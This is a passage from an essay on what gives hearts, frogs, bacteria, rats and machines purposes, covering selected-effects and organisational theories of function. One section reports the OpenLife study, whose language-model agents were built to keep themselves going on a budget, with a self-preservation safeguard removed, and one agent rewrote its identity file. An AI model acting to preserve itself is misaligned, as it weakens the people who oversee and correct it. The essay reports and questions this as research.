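| A passing fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A dangled scrap of dark meat | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A small black disc | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| The experimenter's hand | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage really do attack hands, and even their own limbs.

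The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't distinguish between the descriptions in these columns. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond were flies, then a frog that snapped at a small, dark, moving thing was nearly always snapping at a fly, and both descriptions explain its success equally well. The usual reply is that selection can distinguish between things that always go together, such as the heart's pumping and thumping, when only one of them helped. That reply works for the heart but less well for the frog. Ancestral frogs got nutritious food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the detecting and the eating helped them survive.

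Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's signal means. Millikan argues that it means there is food where the tongue lands, because the snap did the frog good only when food was there. Neander bases the meaning on what the frog's visual system could respond to. It can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so, and Neander concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving is there.

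Paul Pietroski, another philosopher, invented a creature as an objection to Millikan's answer. His kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and happen to escape predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps them escape the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that an animal's state need not be about what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not think of something as food, because nobody can see nutritiousness.

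Neander's answer fits better with how scientists explain vision, and it makes sense of the red flag. It is harder to extend to thoughts about things that can't act on the senses, such as tomorrow. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, thinks no theory of this kind picks out contents as precise as those people attribute to minds. David Papineau and Daniel Dennett think this vagueness isn't a problem for frogs, whose signals may have no precise meaning. That seems reasonable for frogs, but it would be worrying if there were no fact about whether Napoleon was thinking of Russia.

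Papineau also applied the theory to desires, which matter more to the question of purpose. In his view, a desire is for whichever result led past selection to favour it. A desire is for food, for example, if selection favoured desires of that type because they led people to get food. But people often want sex without wanting babies, even if selection favoured the desire because it produced babies. People can also want something nobody has wanted before, such as to dance round a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, and selection can't have favoured a new desire. Papineau can reply that people build new desires out of concepts that got their content from older ones, but then selection explains the content of a particular purpose only indirectly.

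### The trigger and the wiring

Even if selection settles what a heart is for, this seems to make no difference to what the heart does. If two hearts were physically alike, but one had the usual ancestry and the other had none, they would pump equally well. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter describe reasoning that leads some philosophers to deny that functions exist. On this reasoning, a function would have to be a property that exists now and has effects now. A function that consists in facts about the past doesn't meet that standard.

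Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, offered a way round this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He distinguished a triggering cause, which sets off a movement, from a structuring cause, which shaped the mechanism so that the trigger would produce that movement. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ringing. The structuring cause is an electrician's work years ago, which explains why the button rings a bell and doesn't turn on a light.

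Suppose a young frog snaps at a bumblebee and gets stung. Its brain already produced a signal whenever something striped was in view, but the signal did not affect its tongue. The sting changes the connections, and from then on the signal makes the frog turn away. A week later another bee flies past, and the frog ignores it. The sight of the bee is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the fact that the signal went with stinging insects, which is why the signal now controls the tongue. In Dretske's view, what the signal indicates therefore helps explain what the frog does.

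Dretske thought this worked only for learning. Natural selection explains why ponds contain frogs that snap at small moving things, because the other frogs left fewer young. But an individual frog gets its wiring from its genes, before any of its own signals have indicated anything. His later theory allowed inborn states to be about things, but it therefore held that what a state is about can explain an animal's behaviour only if the animal has learned. This surprising restriction means that his answer does not apply to the heart, or even to the frog's ordinary snap at a fly.

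A critic can object that only the wiring matters once it is in place:

P(frog turns away | wiring and history) = P(frog turns away | wiring)

This is correct, but the history could still have been a cause. The same is true of any chain in which the early links act only through the later ones, and the electrician is still a cause of the doorbell's behaviour after he has left. A more serious objection is that the stripes signal acquired the job of indicating danger only as a result of the learning. While the frog was learning, the signal was merely correlated with stings, so the correlation caused the learning and the meaning came afterwards. Dretske could reply that the meaning is just that correlation once the brain has put it to use. This is plausible, but it leaves the meaning with no effects beyond those of the correlation and the wiring.

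### A man with no past

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical duplicate of himself that comes into existence by chance. In the usual telling, it forms when lightning strikes a swamp. The duplicate, known as Swampman, has no ancestors and has learned nothing. He walks to Davidson's house and talks to Davidson's friends, and none of them notices a difference.

On the selected-effects account, Swampman's heart has no function, and on theories like Millikan's and Dretske's his brain states are not about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of sympathetic colleagues, which found that this was their main reason for not accepting such theories.

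Suppose it starts to rain while Swampman is at Davidson's desk, and he gets up and shuts the window. A state in his brain matches the one that would have been Davidson's wish to keep his papers dry. If a surgeon had altered only that state, Swampman would have stayed in his chair. The state therefore passes Woodward's test, just as the woman's wish did in the first example, even though Swampman has never seen paper or rain before. So a purpose does not need a history to cause behavior, whatever else history contributes to it.

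Dretske replied with a story about his car, a Toyota Tercel. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of it, identical except that the needle of what looks like the fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, so it is not failing to do anything, although it is tempting to call it broken. Dretske thought people should correct their intuitions about Swampman in the same way. The comparison is persuasive about Swampman's kidneys but much less so about his mind. If he looks at a ripe tomato and has the experience Davidson would have, it presumably seems to him that something red is in front of him, and that already looks like a state that is about something. Dretske denied that Swampman would have any experiences, which few people find easy to believe.

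Millikan and Neander replied that Swampman doesn't count against their theory. If a liquid on another planet looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up, it would not be water, however strongly people felt that it was. In their view, having thoughts might likewise depend on a hidden fact about a creature's history. The comparison shows only that the intuition about Swampman could be wrong. To conclude that it is wrong, we would need to show that the theory explains ordinary minds better than its rivals do.

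A new mutation raises some of the same difficulty as Swampman. The first animal born with a useful new trait benefits from it just as its descendants will, yet on the selected-effects account the trait has no function in that animal and acquires one only later. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) takes the middle position that Swampman's states come to have content, provided they depend on structures that persist for the right kind of reason. Swampman's heart might qualify quite soon, since after an hour it would still be there partly because it had been pumping. On this view, function depends less on ancestry and more on how a living body keeps itself going.

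### Is reproduction an empty aim?

Midgley (2011) distrusted attempts to explain living things by their evolutionary function. In *Why The Idea Of Purpose Won't Go Away*, she pointed out that biologists officially reject teleology but explain each feature of human life by its contribution to reproduction. This implies that life does have an aim, which is to perpetuate itself. She called this aim empty because it is circular. It is hard to see what any of it is for if hearts are for keeping animals alive and animals are for producing more animals with hearts.

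Cummins had made a similar objection in 1975 to accounts that define functions by their contribution to the survival of the species. If survival of the species is itself a function of the organism, explaining why will require a further function. If it is not, it is unclear why effects that promote survival should count as functions and other effects should not.

A defender of selected effects can answer that reproduction is part of the process that determined which hearts exist today, not an aim. Each heart helped to bring about later hearts, not itself, so the explanation is no more circular than explaining chickens by eggs and those eggs by earlier chickens. Effects on survival get special treatment because they explain why the part is there, which was Wright's original idea. This seems right as far as it goes, but it limits what calling a heart defective can mean, as most defenders openly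 accept. If reproduction isn't an aim, then a defective heart is only one that can't do what earlier hearts did to keep the line going. This leaves open whether the heart ought to pump, or whether pumping is good for anyone.

In Big Questions Online's *Do We Need Purposes in Biology?*, the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse argues that natural selection makes living things look designed. This is why, he says, it is useful to ask what the plates on a stegosaurus's back were for (he thinks they controlled its temperature) and silly to ask what the moon is for. But he adds that such purposes do not exist in the real world, and that people impose them on nature to make sense of it. He may be conceding too much, because which effects of a trait helped it spread is a fact about the past, not about how anyone thinks.

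Midgley's alternative was to treat living things as subjects, with needs, tendencies and directions of their own. Her argument was strongest when applied to human motives. In a related book chapter, she criticised sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, for preferring "occult dynastic motives" to obvious social ones. A father who sits up all night with a sick child wants the child to get better. Natural selection may well explain why human beings care so much about their children, but it doesn't follow that the father's real aim is to spread his genes. Papineau's theory of desire risks the same confusion when applied to what people want from sex. Midgley also noted that Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, thought people naturally more affectionate and cooperative than any of their relatives. None of this counts against the selected-effects account of the heart, because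 a heart has no motives.

### Training as selection

Natural selection is not the only process that keeps things because of what they do. Papineau and Dretske counted some kinds of learning, Millikan counted the spread of ideas and habits through a culture, and Garson has argued for including the way a developing brain keeps some of its connections and loses others. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight, which is just a number. The weights usually start out random. During training, the computer runs the network on examples, measures its error, *L*, and adjusts every weight, *w*, slightly:

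new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The last term is how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little, and *η* sets the size of the step. Each step therefore moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. After enough steps, a network that started out no better than chance might reliably pick out the photographs that contain a fly.

Suppose that one group of connections in the finished network detects wings. Training gave those connections their current strengths because detecting wings reduced the error, an explanation that comes close to Wright's formula. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use this kind of reasoning in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) to argue that training can give some of a language model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Training also fits Dretske's requirement, since it changes the individual system's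 wiring in response to what its signals correlate with.

However, natural selection works on a population of variants, some of which do better than others. Garson's general definition of function keeps this condition, although he does not insist that the variants reproduce. Ordinary training involves only one network. The computer calculates which change to a weight would help and makes it, so the new value has done nothing useful before it is set. But a thing can be there because of what it does only if it, or something of its type, has already done it.

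The difference is real but may not matter much. Each adjustment is tiny, and the wing-detecting connections will usually have been detecting wings, badly at first, through thousands of adjustments that could have weakened them but strengthened them instead. Their past performance explains why they are still there. Someone who cares more about that explanation than about competition has little reason to exclude them. Anyone who does exclude them should probably also exclude the frog that learned to avoid bees, unless connections in its brain turn out to have been competing.

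Engineers also choose the examples and decide what counts as an error. Theories like Millikan's are meant to explain how anything can be about something in the first place, so the selection they rely on must not depend on anyone's intentions. If it does, the network's functions may come from its makers, as the sundial's do. But a shepherd who breeds only from his keenest dogs also intends the result, and nobody thinks this makes a sheepdog's eagerness to chase sheep the shepherd's. The engineers' involvement leaves open whether a purpose that comes from training is original or derived, but it doesn't prevent training from producing functions.

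The frog's problem also arises in trained networks. If every fly in the training photographs was sitting on a green leaf, a network that detected green leaves would have had as low an error as one that detected flies. Engineers have repeatedly found that networks had learned something other than what was intended. If this network responds to an empty leaf, then by Neander's reasoning it is correctly detecting what training made it sensitive to, but by Millikan's it has made a mistake, because its responses reduced the error only when there was a fly.

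## A bacterium: purpose as self-maintenance

On the selection account, what a heart is for depends on what earlier hearts did. Some philosophers instead base purpose on how a living body now rebuilds the parts that keep it alive. They think this gives even the simplest organisms purposes of their own, which no thermostat has. They often use the example of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long that swims towards sugar.

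### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

*E. coli* cannot steer toward anything. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes how each cell has six to eight flagella, stiff filaments that it rotates like corkscrews. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell in a fairly straight run, which lasts about a second on average. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. Howard Berg discovered this pattern in the 1970s by tracking swimming cells, according to *The type IV pilus steering committee*.

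The cell climbs a chemical gradient by changing how often it tumbles. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains that *E. coli* compares the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a moment ago. If there is more sugar than before, the cell tumbles less often and so keeps going the same way. Some other organisms instead compare the concentrations at their front and back.

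This requires a memory, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes its chemistry. Receptor proteins in the cell's membrane detect the sugar and make an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA normally attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then makes the cell tumble, so more sugar means fewer tumbles. Another enzyme, CheR, adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and a fourth protein, the enzyme CheB, removes them. Changes in the tags cancel out the effect of the sugar after a short delay, so the tags act as a record of how much sugar there was a few seconds ago.

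A simplified equation shows how the comparison works. Let *c* be the concentration now, *m* the remembered concentration and *s* the cell's sensitivity:

tumbles per second = 1 − *s*(*c* − *m*)

In plain water *c* and *m* are equal, and the cell tumbles about once a second. Suppose that swimming up the gradient keeps *c* far enough above *m* to halve that rate. Upward runs will then last two seconds on average and cover about 0.07 millimetres, twice the usual distance. Even if downward runs keep their usual length, the cell will gradually move up the gradient. If it reaches a region where sugar is plentiful but evenly spread, *m* rises to equal *c* and the cell goes back to tumbling once a second. Unlike a thermostat, it has no fixed target level.

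The cell's memory has to be short. Collisions with water molecules can turn the cell 90 degrees off course in ten seconds, so comparing the present with the distant past would be of little use in judging the direction it is now facing. Even so, *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* reports that *E. coli* can follow a gradient in which the concentration takes about a centimetre, thousands of times the cell's length, to change substantially.

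Geneticists have intervened on this memory directly. Mutants without CheR hardly ever tumble, mutants without CheB tumble almost constantly, and both are bad at climbing gradients. The memory therefore passes Woodward's test as a cause of where the bacterium goes. But a thermostat's setting passes the same test as a cause of the room's temperature, so steering alone can't explain why anyone would credit the bacterium with a purpose of its own.

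### From Kant's watch to a hungry cell

A bacterium that runs out of food can no longer replace its proteins as they break down, and eventually it dies. A thermostat keeps working even if the room freezes. Many philosophers think this difference is why sugar can be good for the bacterium itself, while a warm room is good for the people in it and not for the thermostat.

The idea goes back to Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which contrasts living things with a watch. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, and a watch can't replace a missing wheel. A tree, however, makes leaves, which in turn feed the tree. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, "both cause and effect of itself". Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, separates two requirements in Kant's account. The first is that the parts depend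 on their relation to the whole, which a watch also meets because the watchmaker planned it as a whole. The second, which only organisms meet, is that the parts produce one another. Kant did not claim, however, that such purposes really exist in nature.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that an organism, unlike a stone, lasts only by constantly replacing its material. Its existence therefore depends on what it does, and Jonas took this to be the beginning of concern for oneself. He accused the cyberneticists, who called homing torpedoes purposeful, of confusing *serving* a purpose with *having* one.

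The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same feature of life more exactly in the 1970s. They called it autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell is a network of chemical processes that makes its own components, including the membrane around it. At the time they concluded that living things were machines without purposes. Varela later changed his mind, and in *Life after Kant* (2002) he and Andreas Weber argued that an organism's purposes are real. Maturana did not follow him. *Living systems* compares the two resulting approaches, which agree about most of the biology but disagree about whether it requires talk of purposes. Self-production evidently doesn't settle the matter without a further argument about why staying in existence should count as a goal.

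Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in Varela's later view. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, and a starving cell still does, so self-production alone can't explain why starving is already bad for it. Di Paolo added a requirement he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can register whether it is moving towards or away from the limits within which it can survive, and can act to reverse direction before it reaches them.

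*E. coli* fits this description only in part. In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim towards it, and that ordinary cells swim towards a similar chemical that they can't feed on. So whether a substance benefits the cell makes no immediate difference to whether the cell swims towards it. The benefit explains why the cell is still alive, and past benefits explain why it has receptors for galactose. Another receptor, Aer, comes closer to what Di Paolo had in mind, because it responds to the state of the cell's own energy production.

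### Three conditions for a function

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turned the idea of self-production into a definition. They wanted functions to explain why a part is there, as selection does, but also to depend on what the part does now. In their definition, a trait T has a function in a self-maintaining system S, with organisation O, if and only if:

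- **C1.** T contributes to the maintenance of O.
- **C2.** T is produced and maintained under some constraints exerted by O.
- **C3.** S is organisationally differentiated.

A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. Mossio and his co-authors call the loop formed by C1 and C2 "closure". A system is differentiated if it produces distinct structures, each of which helps to maintain the whole in its own way. The membrane of a cell keeps chemicals concentrated inside it, for example, while its DNA serves as a template for new proteins. Applied to *E. coli* and its surroundings, the conditions give these results:

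| Item | C1 | C2 | C3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a function |
| Sugar receptor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a function |
| Sugar in the water | Yes | No | Yes | Useful, but has no function |
| Flagellum that can't turn | No | Yes | Yes | Defective |

The receptor counts as functional even though a cell can live without one in a well-stirred flask. Mossio and colleagues treat human eyes the same way. A blind person survives, but only by organising daily life differently, and a sighted person's way of life depends on sight.

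This account and the selected-effects account often, but not always, agree about what has a function. On this account, Swampman's heart would have a function from its first beat, because it would already be keeping alive the body that maintains it. A part that no longer does anything useful would have no function, whatever it did in earlier generations. The heart's thumping could even acquire a secondary function if it helped doctors to diagnose the patient and keep her alive. Some readers will find this too generous.

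Reproduction is a more serious difficulty, because an *E. coli* cell does not need the machinery that splits it in two to keep itself going. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual. They suggest that these traits help maintain a larger system, such as a line of organisms, which in turn produces new individuals, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems. Explaining a cell's machinery by what earlier generations did with theirs is also hard to distinguish from explaining it by selection.

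Cuciniello discusses another objection, by the philosopher Thomas Teufel, to the idea that a whole can produce itself. Suppose a bacterium makes proteins at noon, and by one o'clock they have become part of it. If the bacterium at one is strictly the same thing as the bacterium at noon, it has caused itself, which seems impossible. If it isn't the same, one thing has caused a later one, as happens everywhere in nature. Defenders of purposes could probably accept the second description. They would have to give up Kant's phrase about being cause and effect of oneself, but could still claim that the cell's present activity is among the causes of its future parts.

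Cuciniello thinks that the simpler versions of the organisational account reconcile purpose with mechanism. But purpose then means little more than keeping a stable organisation going, which describes an embryo poorly because its organisation has to change.

### Candle flames and storms

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane sustains itself by drawing in warm, moist air. Garson objects that the kind of closure Mossio describes occurs in many simple systems that nobody would call alive.

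Mossio and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They agree that a flame has closure, and that closure gives it a kind of norm, because it has to stay hot or go out. But they deny that anything in a flame has a function, since a flame is a single pattern and not a set of structures with different jobs. A burning candle, however, also has a pool of melted wax around its wick. The flame makes the pool and the pool feeds the flame, and the two can be identified separately. If two structures are too few, Mossio and colleagues need to say how many are enough, and the difference between flames and organisms begins to look like one of degree.

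Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use a different criterion: whether a thing makes its own parts. A cell makes its own large molecules from simpler materials and assembles them into a working whole, whereas a flame depends on wax it did not make. This criterion excludes flames and storms more clearly, but it doesn't explain why stopping should be bad for a thing just because it makes its own parts.

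Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity is more helpful here. A flame shrinks and dies when the wax runs low, but it does nothing to find more, whereas a hungry bacterium swims in search of food. If that is the relevant difference, then self-maintenance, which the flame also has, is only half of what gives the bacterium a purpose. The other half is the sort of feedback that a thermostat has, though the thermostat's feedback doesn't help keep it in existence.

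### An elephant's heart and an air conditioner's pump

In *Organisms*, Nicholson (2013) uses self-maintenance to argue that organisms are not machines. He grants that both use energy to do work and have parts that operate together towards some end. But a machine's end lies outside it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, whereas the pump in an air conditioner circulates fluid for the good of the air conditioner's owner. Nicholson infers that a machine as a whole has a function, since it is good for something, whereas only the parts of an organism have functions.

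Nicholson connects this with where the parts come from. Someone has to make a machine's parts before the machine exists, then notice when they wear out and replace them, whereas an organism makes and repairs its own parts. When people use animals and plants for their own ends, he thinks they are adding a further purpose to an organism that already had one.

Several recent works extend the contrast to artificial intelligence. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) compares an AI system to a bed. The wood of a bed can burn or rot by its own nature, but people have imposed on it the purpose of being slept on. Similarly, silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but the system's objectives come from its training and its users. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) points out that when the power fails in a data centre, the hardware only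 stops executing instructions, whereas an organism whose metabolism stops begins to decay. Its conclusion that metabolism is the outward appearance of a subject depends on idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental.

The observation about decay doesn't depend on idealism, but it has exceptions. Laboratories routinely keep *E. coli* in freezers at about −80°C, where its metabolism practically stops, and thaw it years later. A frozen cell is no more maintaining itself than a switched-off computer is. Nicholson could reply that the cell has kept the ability to maintain itself, which a computer never had. This is fair, but the difference then lies in what the two can do when they are running, and engineers might change what a machine can do.

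### Is a living thing beyond computation?

Jaeger and colleagues think that no such change would be enough if the machine still ran on algorithms, which are finite sets of instructions that a computer can carry out. They argue roughly as follows:

1. An organism's surroundings have endlessly many features, and before it can solve any problem it must pick out the ones that matter.
2. Things matter only to something that has goals of its own, and an organism has them because it must keep itself in existence.
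3. It does this through a closed loop, in which everything that produces something is itself a product of something else in the organism.
4. No algorithm can capture such a loop completely.
5. So an organism's agency, meaning its ability to act on its own behalf, is not computation.

Steps 3 and 4 come from the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. An enzyme in *E. coli* helps make the materials for new proteins, and is itself a protein the cell made. In Aristotle's terms, the efficient cause is inside the thing it produces, as if a statue contained its own sculptor. Rosen claimed to show mathematically that a computer model of a system like this must leave something out. Jaeger and colleagues call this a conjecture, though they describe his reasoning as rigorous.

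Other researchers dispute it. In a 2009 paper, Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote out Rosen's closed loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language that underlies many programming languages. They concluded that a computer could in principle simulate the loop, although they allowed that life might have other features that a computer can't simulate. A program can contain circular definitions, so circularity alone is not a good reason to think that something can't be computed.

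Even if step 4 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can leave something out of a bacterium without leaving out whatever makes it an agent. The equation for tumbling leaves out nearly everything about the cell and still accounts for how it climbs a gradient. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly reply that whoever wrote the equation had already decided that sugar was what mattered, and that deciding what matters is the problem an algorithm never has to solve. But a single bacterium doesn't solve it either. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that bacteria can tell good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations of ancestors. The cell inherited its response to sugar from that process of natural selection.

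They also hold that organisms anticipate the future and that machines only react. They describe the bacterium's "predictive model" as an inherited habit that usually leads to food and involves no awareness or explicit representation. By that standard, a thermostat's wiring contains the prediction that turning on the heater will warm the room. To exclude the thermostat, they have to return to the claim that it has nothing at stake, and their argument about computation then adds little to Jonas's.

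### Hunger strikers and bursting bacteria

Jaeger and colleagues hold that the most basic goal of every living being is to keep itself alive, but some living things act against their own survival. A woman on hunger strike knows what food would do for her and refuses it, and that purpose is as much her own as any purpose could be. Even bacteria can do this, without knowing it. Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, poisons that kill rival bacteria, and a cell releases its colicins by bursting. An account based on the upkeep of the individual cell cannot explain this. Selection easily can, because the cell's relatives carry the same genes, are immune to the poison and benefit from having fewer rivals.

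Defenders can answer that a creature must maintain itself to have any purposes, but that not all of its purposes need to be about survival. *A Matter of Time* (2026) allows for this. It accepts that a precarious system's continued existence sets a standard of success and failure, but argues that full agency also requires the ability to adjust one's actions in light of what has not happened yet. A hunger striker thinking about next month's negotiations has that ability.

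This is a sensible reply, but it weakens the case against machines. If the striker's aim does nothing for her survival, her metabolism explains why she is alive to have the aim, and perhaps why anything ever mattered to her, but not what makes this particular aim hers. Whatever does explain that, such as how the aim fits with her other beliefs and commitments, might conceivably exist in something without a metabolism.

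### Machines with something to lose

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), a group in Japan, tried to give computer programs a reason to keep themselves going. They set up six agents based on language models, which are programs trained to produce text. Each agent had a lasting memory, internet access and a fixed monthly budget, and every call to the language model cost money. The researchers treated an empty budget as death. They assigned no tasks and watched for about twelve weeks to see what the agents did to carry on.

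At first, a program woke the agents every five minutes, and one agent used most of its daily budget waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, that agent named itself sami and rewrote the file describing who it is to begin with a greeting to the next self to wake up. Other agents changed their approach when mass posting brought little response. The researchers also report that the project earned its first outside income.

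Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have made artificial life, and their agents differ from a bacterium in important ways. People created the agents' accounts, repaired their failures and made the changes they requested. The researchers had also removed a clause against self-preservation from the original software, so some of the agents' interest in survival may reflect how people set them up. Most importantly, the agents' "death" was defined by a rule about their budgets. A bacterium that runs out of sugar starts to break down, but when an agent's budget reached zero, nothing would have happened to the computers or the stored files unless somebody decided to delete them.

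Researchers can also build self-maintenance into a simulation. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* describes a search for moving patterns that keep their shape when they run into obstacles. The patterns form in cellular automata, which are grids in which each square changes according to the state of its neighbours. Such a pattern maintains itself through its own activity, but only within the grid. Jaeger and colleagues would say that it imitates self-maintenance, just as a simulated storm imitates rain without making anything wet. A critic could answer that the pattern is a real process in a real computer. But the pattern maintains only a shape, and someone else has to maintain the computer and its power supply.

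Whether this matters depends on how much of the biology the argument needs. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes an attempt to keep the general principles of self-maintenance and adaptation while leaving out the chemistry. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* goes much further and attributes "synthetic teleology" to AI agents that generate and revise their own objectives. On its definition, a system has a goal if its operations keep bringing what happens into line with what the system predicted. This is feedback again, and an elaborate machine may well have more of it than a thermostat, but that does not show that anything can go well or badly for the machine.

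A machine that mined its own materials, made its own parts and broke down if it failed to do so would be a much harder case for Nicholson, since he could not dismiss it just because engineers had designed it. Synthetic biologists hope to build a living cell from scratch. If they ever built an *E. coli* from bottled chemicals, it would feed, repair itself and swim towards sugar like any other. By Nicholson's standard, its purposes would belong to it rather than to its makers.

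## A rat and a maze network: testing for a represented goal

*E. coli* cells that cannot feed on galactose still swim towards it, so whatever steers them does not depend on whether they can use the sugar. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might likewise press only because pressing has brought food before, with no internal state that represents the food. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested this by making the food unappealing to the rat and seeing whether it still presses. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence have asked a similar question about trained neural networks, whose internal states they can edit directly.

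### Spoiling the reward

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike explained animal learning by his Law of Effect. A reward strengthens the link between a situation and the action that came before the reward, so a rat that gets food for pressing a lever is more likely to press when it is next in the same box. This stimulus–response link connects the box with pressing and does not include the food. On the rival view, the rat has learned that pressing brings food, and it presses because it wants food. Both views predict that a rewarded rat will press more, so watching it learn can't show which is right.

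The two views make different predictions if the food loses its value after training. Adams and Dickinson tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything (a test in extinction). In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the control group.

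Experimenters usually create the aversion with lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, the rats eat one food and get an injection of lithium chloride, and on another day they eat a different food and get harmless salt water. They go through this cycle five times without access to the levers.

The design satisfies Woodward's conditions unusually well. The experimenters want to change only what the food is worth to the rat, and they have to block every other route by which the illness could affect pressing. Adams and Dickinson gave both groups an aversion, so a general loss of appetite or energy cannot explain the difference. The rats do not fall ill at the lever, so they have no reason to connect the lever with nausea. No food arrives during the test, so a nasty taste cannot punish the rat for pressing. Adams and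 Dickinson also confirmed, in later tests where pressing produced food again, that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Their result was:

P(press | do(rat dislikes earned food)) < P(press | do(rat dislikes free food))

A stimulus–response link predicts that the two groups will press equally often. The food strengthened the link while the rat still liked it, and the rat's later dislike of the food can't weaken the link until the rat presses and gets the food again. But the experimental rats pressed less before that had happened. They must have combined two things they had learned at different times: that pressing brings these pellets, and that these pellets are disgusting. Something in the rat therefore stood for the pellets while there were none in the box, and it affected whether the rat pressed. That fits the definition of a represented goal. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual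 Processes* quotes Dickinson's 1985 conclusion that "the laboratory rat fits the teleological model".

### How much the rat has to represent

*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* discusses a more modest explanation, proposed by the psychologist John Donahoe and his colleagues, in which the lever itself can call up the value of the food. A rat that now dislikes the pellets would find the lever less attractive, much as people may avoid a restaurant where they once had food poisoning. The rat would not have to know that *pressing* the lever brings food.

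An experiment that Dickinson and his colleagues published in 1996 makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Their rats could push a pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When the rats no longer wanted one of the foods, they pushed less in the direction that earned it. The pole was the same for both directions, so a less attractive pole cannot explain the choice.

What a rat represents can also be out of date. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for a drink. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the others had to do the reverse. In one session the drink was sugar solution. Eight rats got lithium chloride straight afterwards, and the other eight got it six hours later, when they were much less likely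 to connect the illness with the sugar. The groups had worked at almost the same rate in that session:

| Action | Injected at once | Injected six hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Opening action, times per minute | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Action just before the drink, times per minute | 6.9 | 6.5 |

The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the action that had come just before the drink significantly less than the others, but they performed the first action just as often. In a second experiment, every rat got the injection immediately, but half were then allowed to taste the sugar again. Those rats performed the first action less.

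Balleine and colleagues conclude that the rat's first action depends on a value it has learned by tasting, while the action nearest the drink depends on a simpler conditioned reaction. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that a single illness could put rats off an action without any further tasting. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to the action's position, because Rescorla's rats pressed or pulled directly before getting the food. If they are right, a rat that has been ill but has not tasted the sugar again still begins to work for it because its record of the sugar's value hasn't changed, so even a wrong record can explain what the rat does.

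### When pressing becomes a habit

Rats that have learned to dislike the food usually still press the lever a little. This seems puzzling because if pressing is a habit, the rats should not have slowed down, and if it serves a goal, they should have stopped. Butterfill (2022), in *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, resolves the puzzle by applying "habitual" to the processes behind an action rather than to the action itself, so a goal-directed process and a habitual one can both influence the same press. Dickinson likewise suspected that the remaining pressing came from a stimulus–response link.

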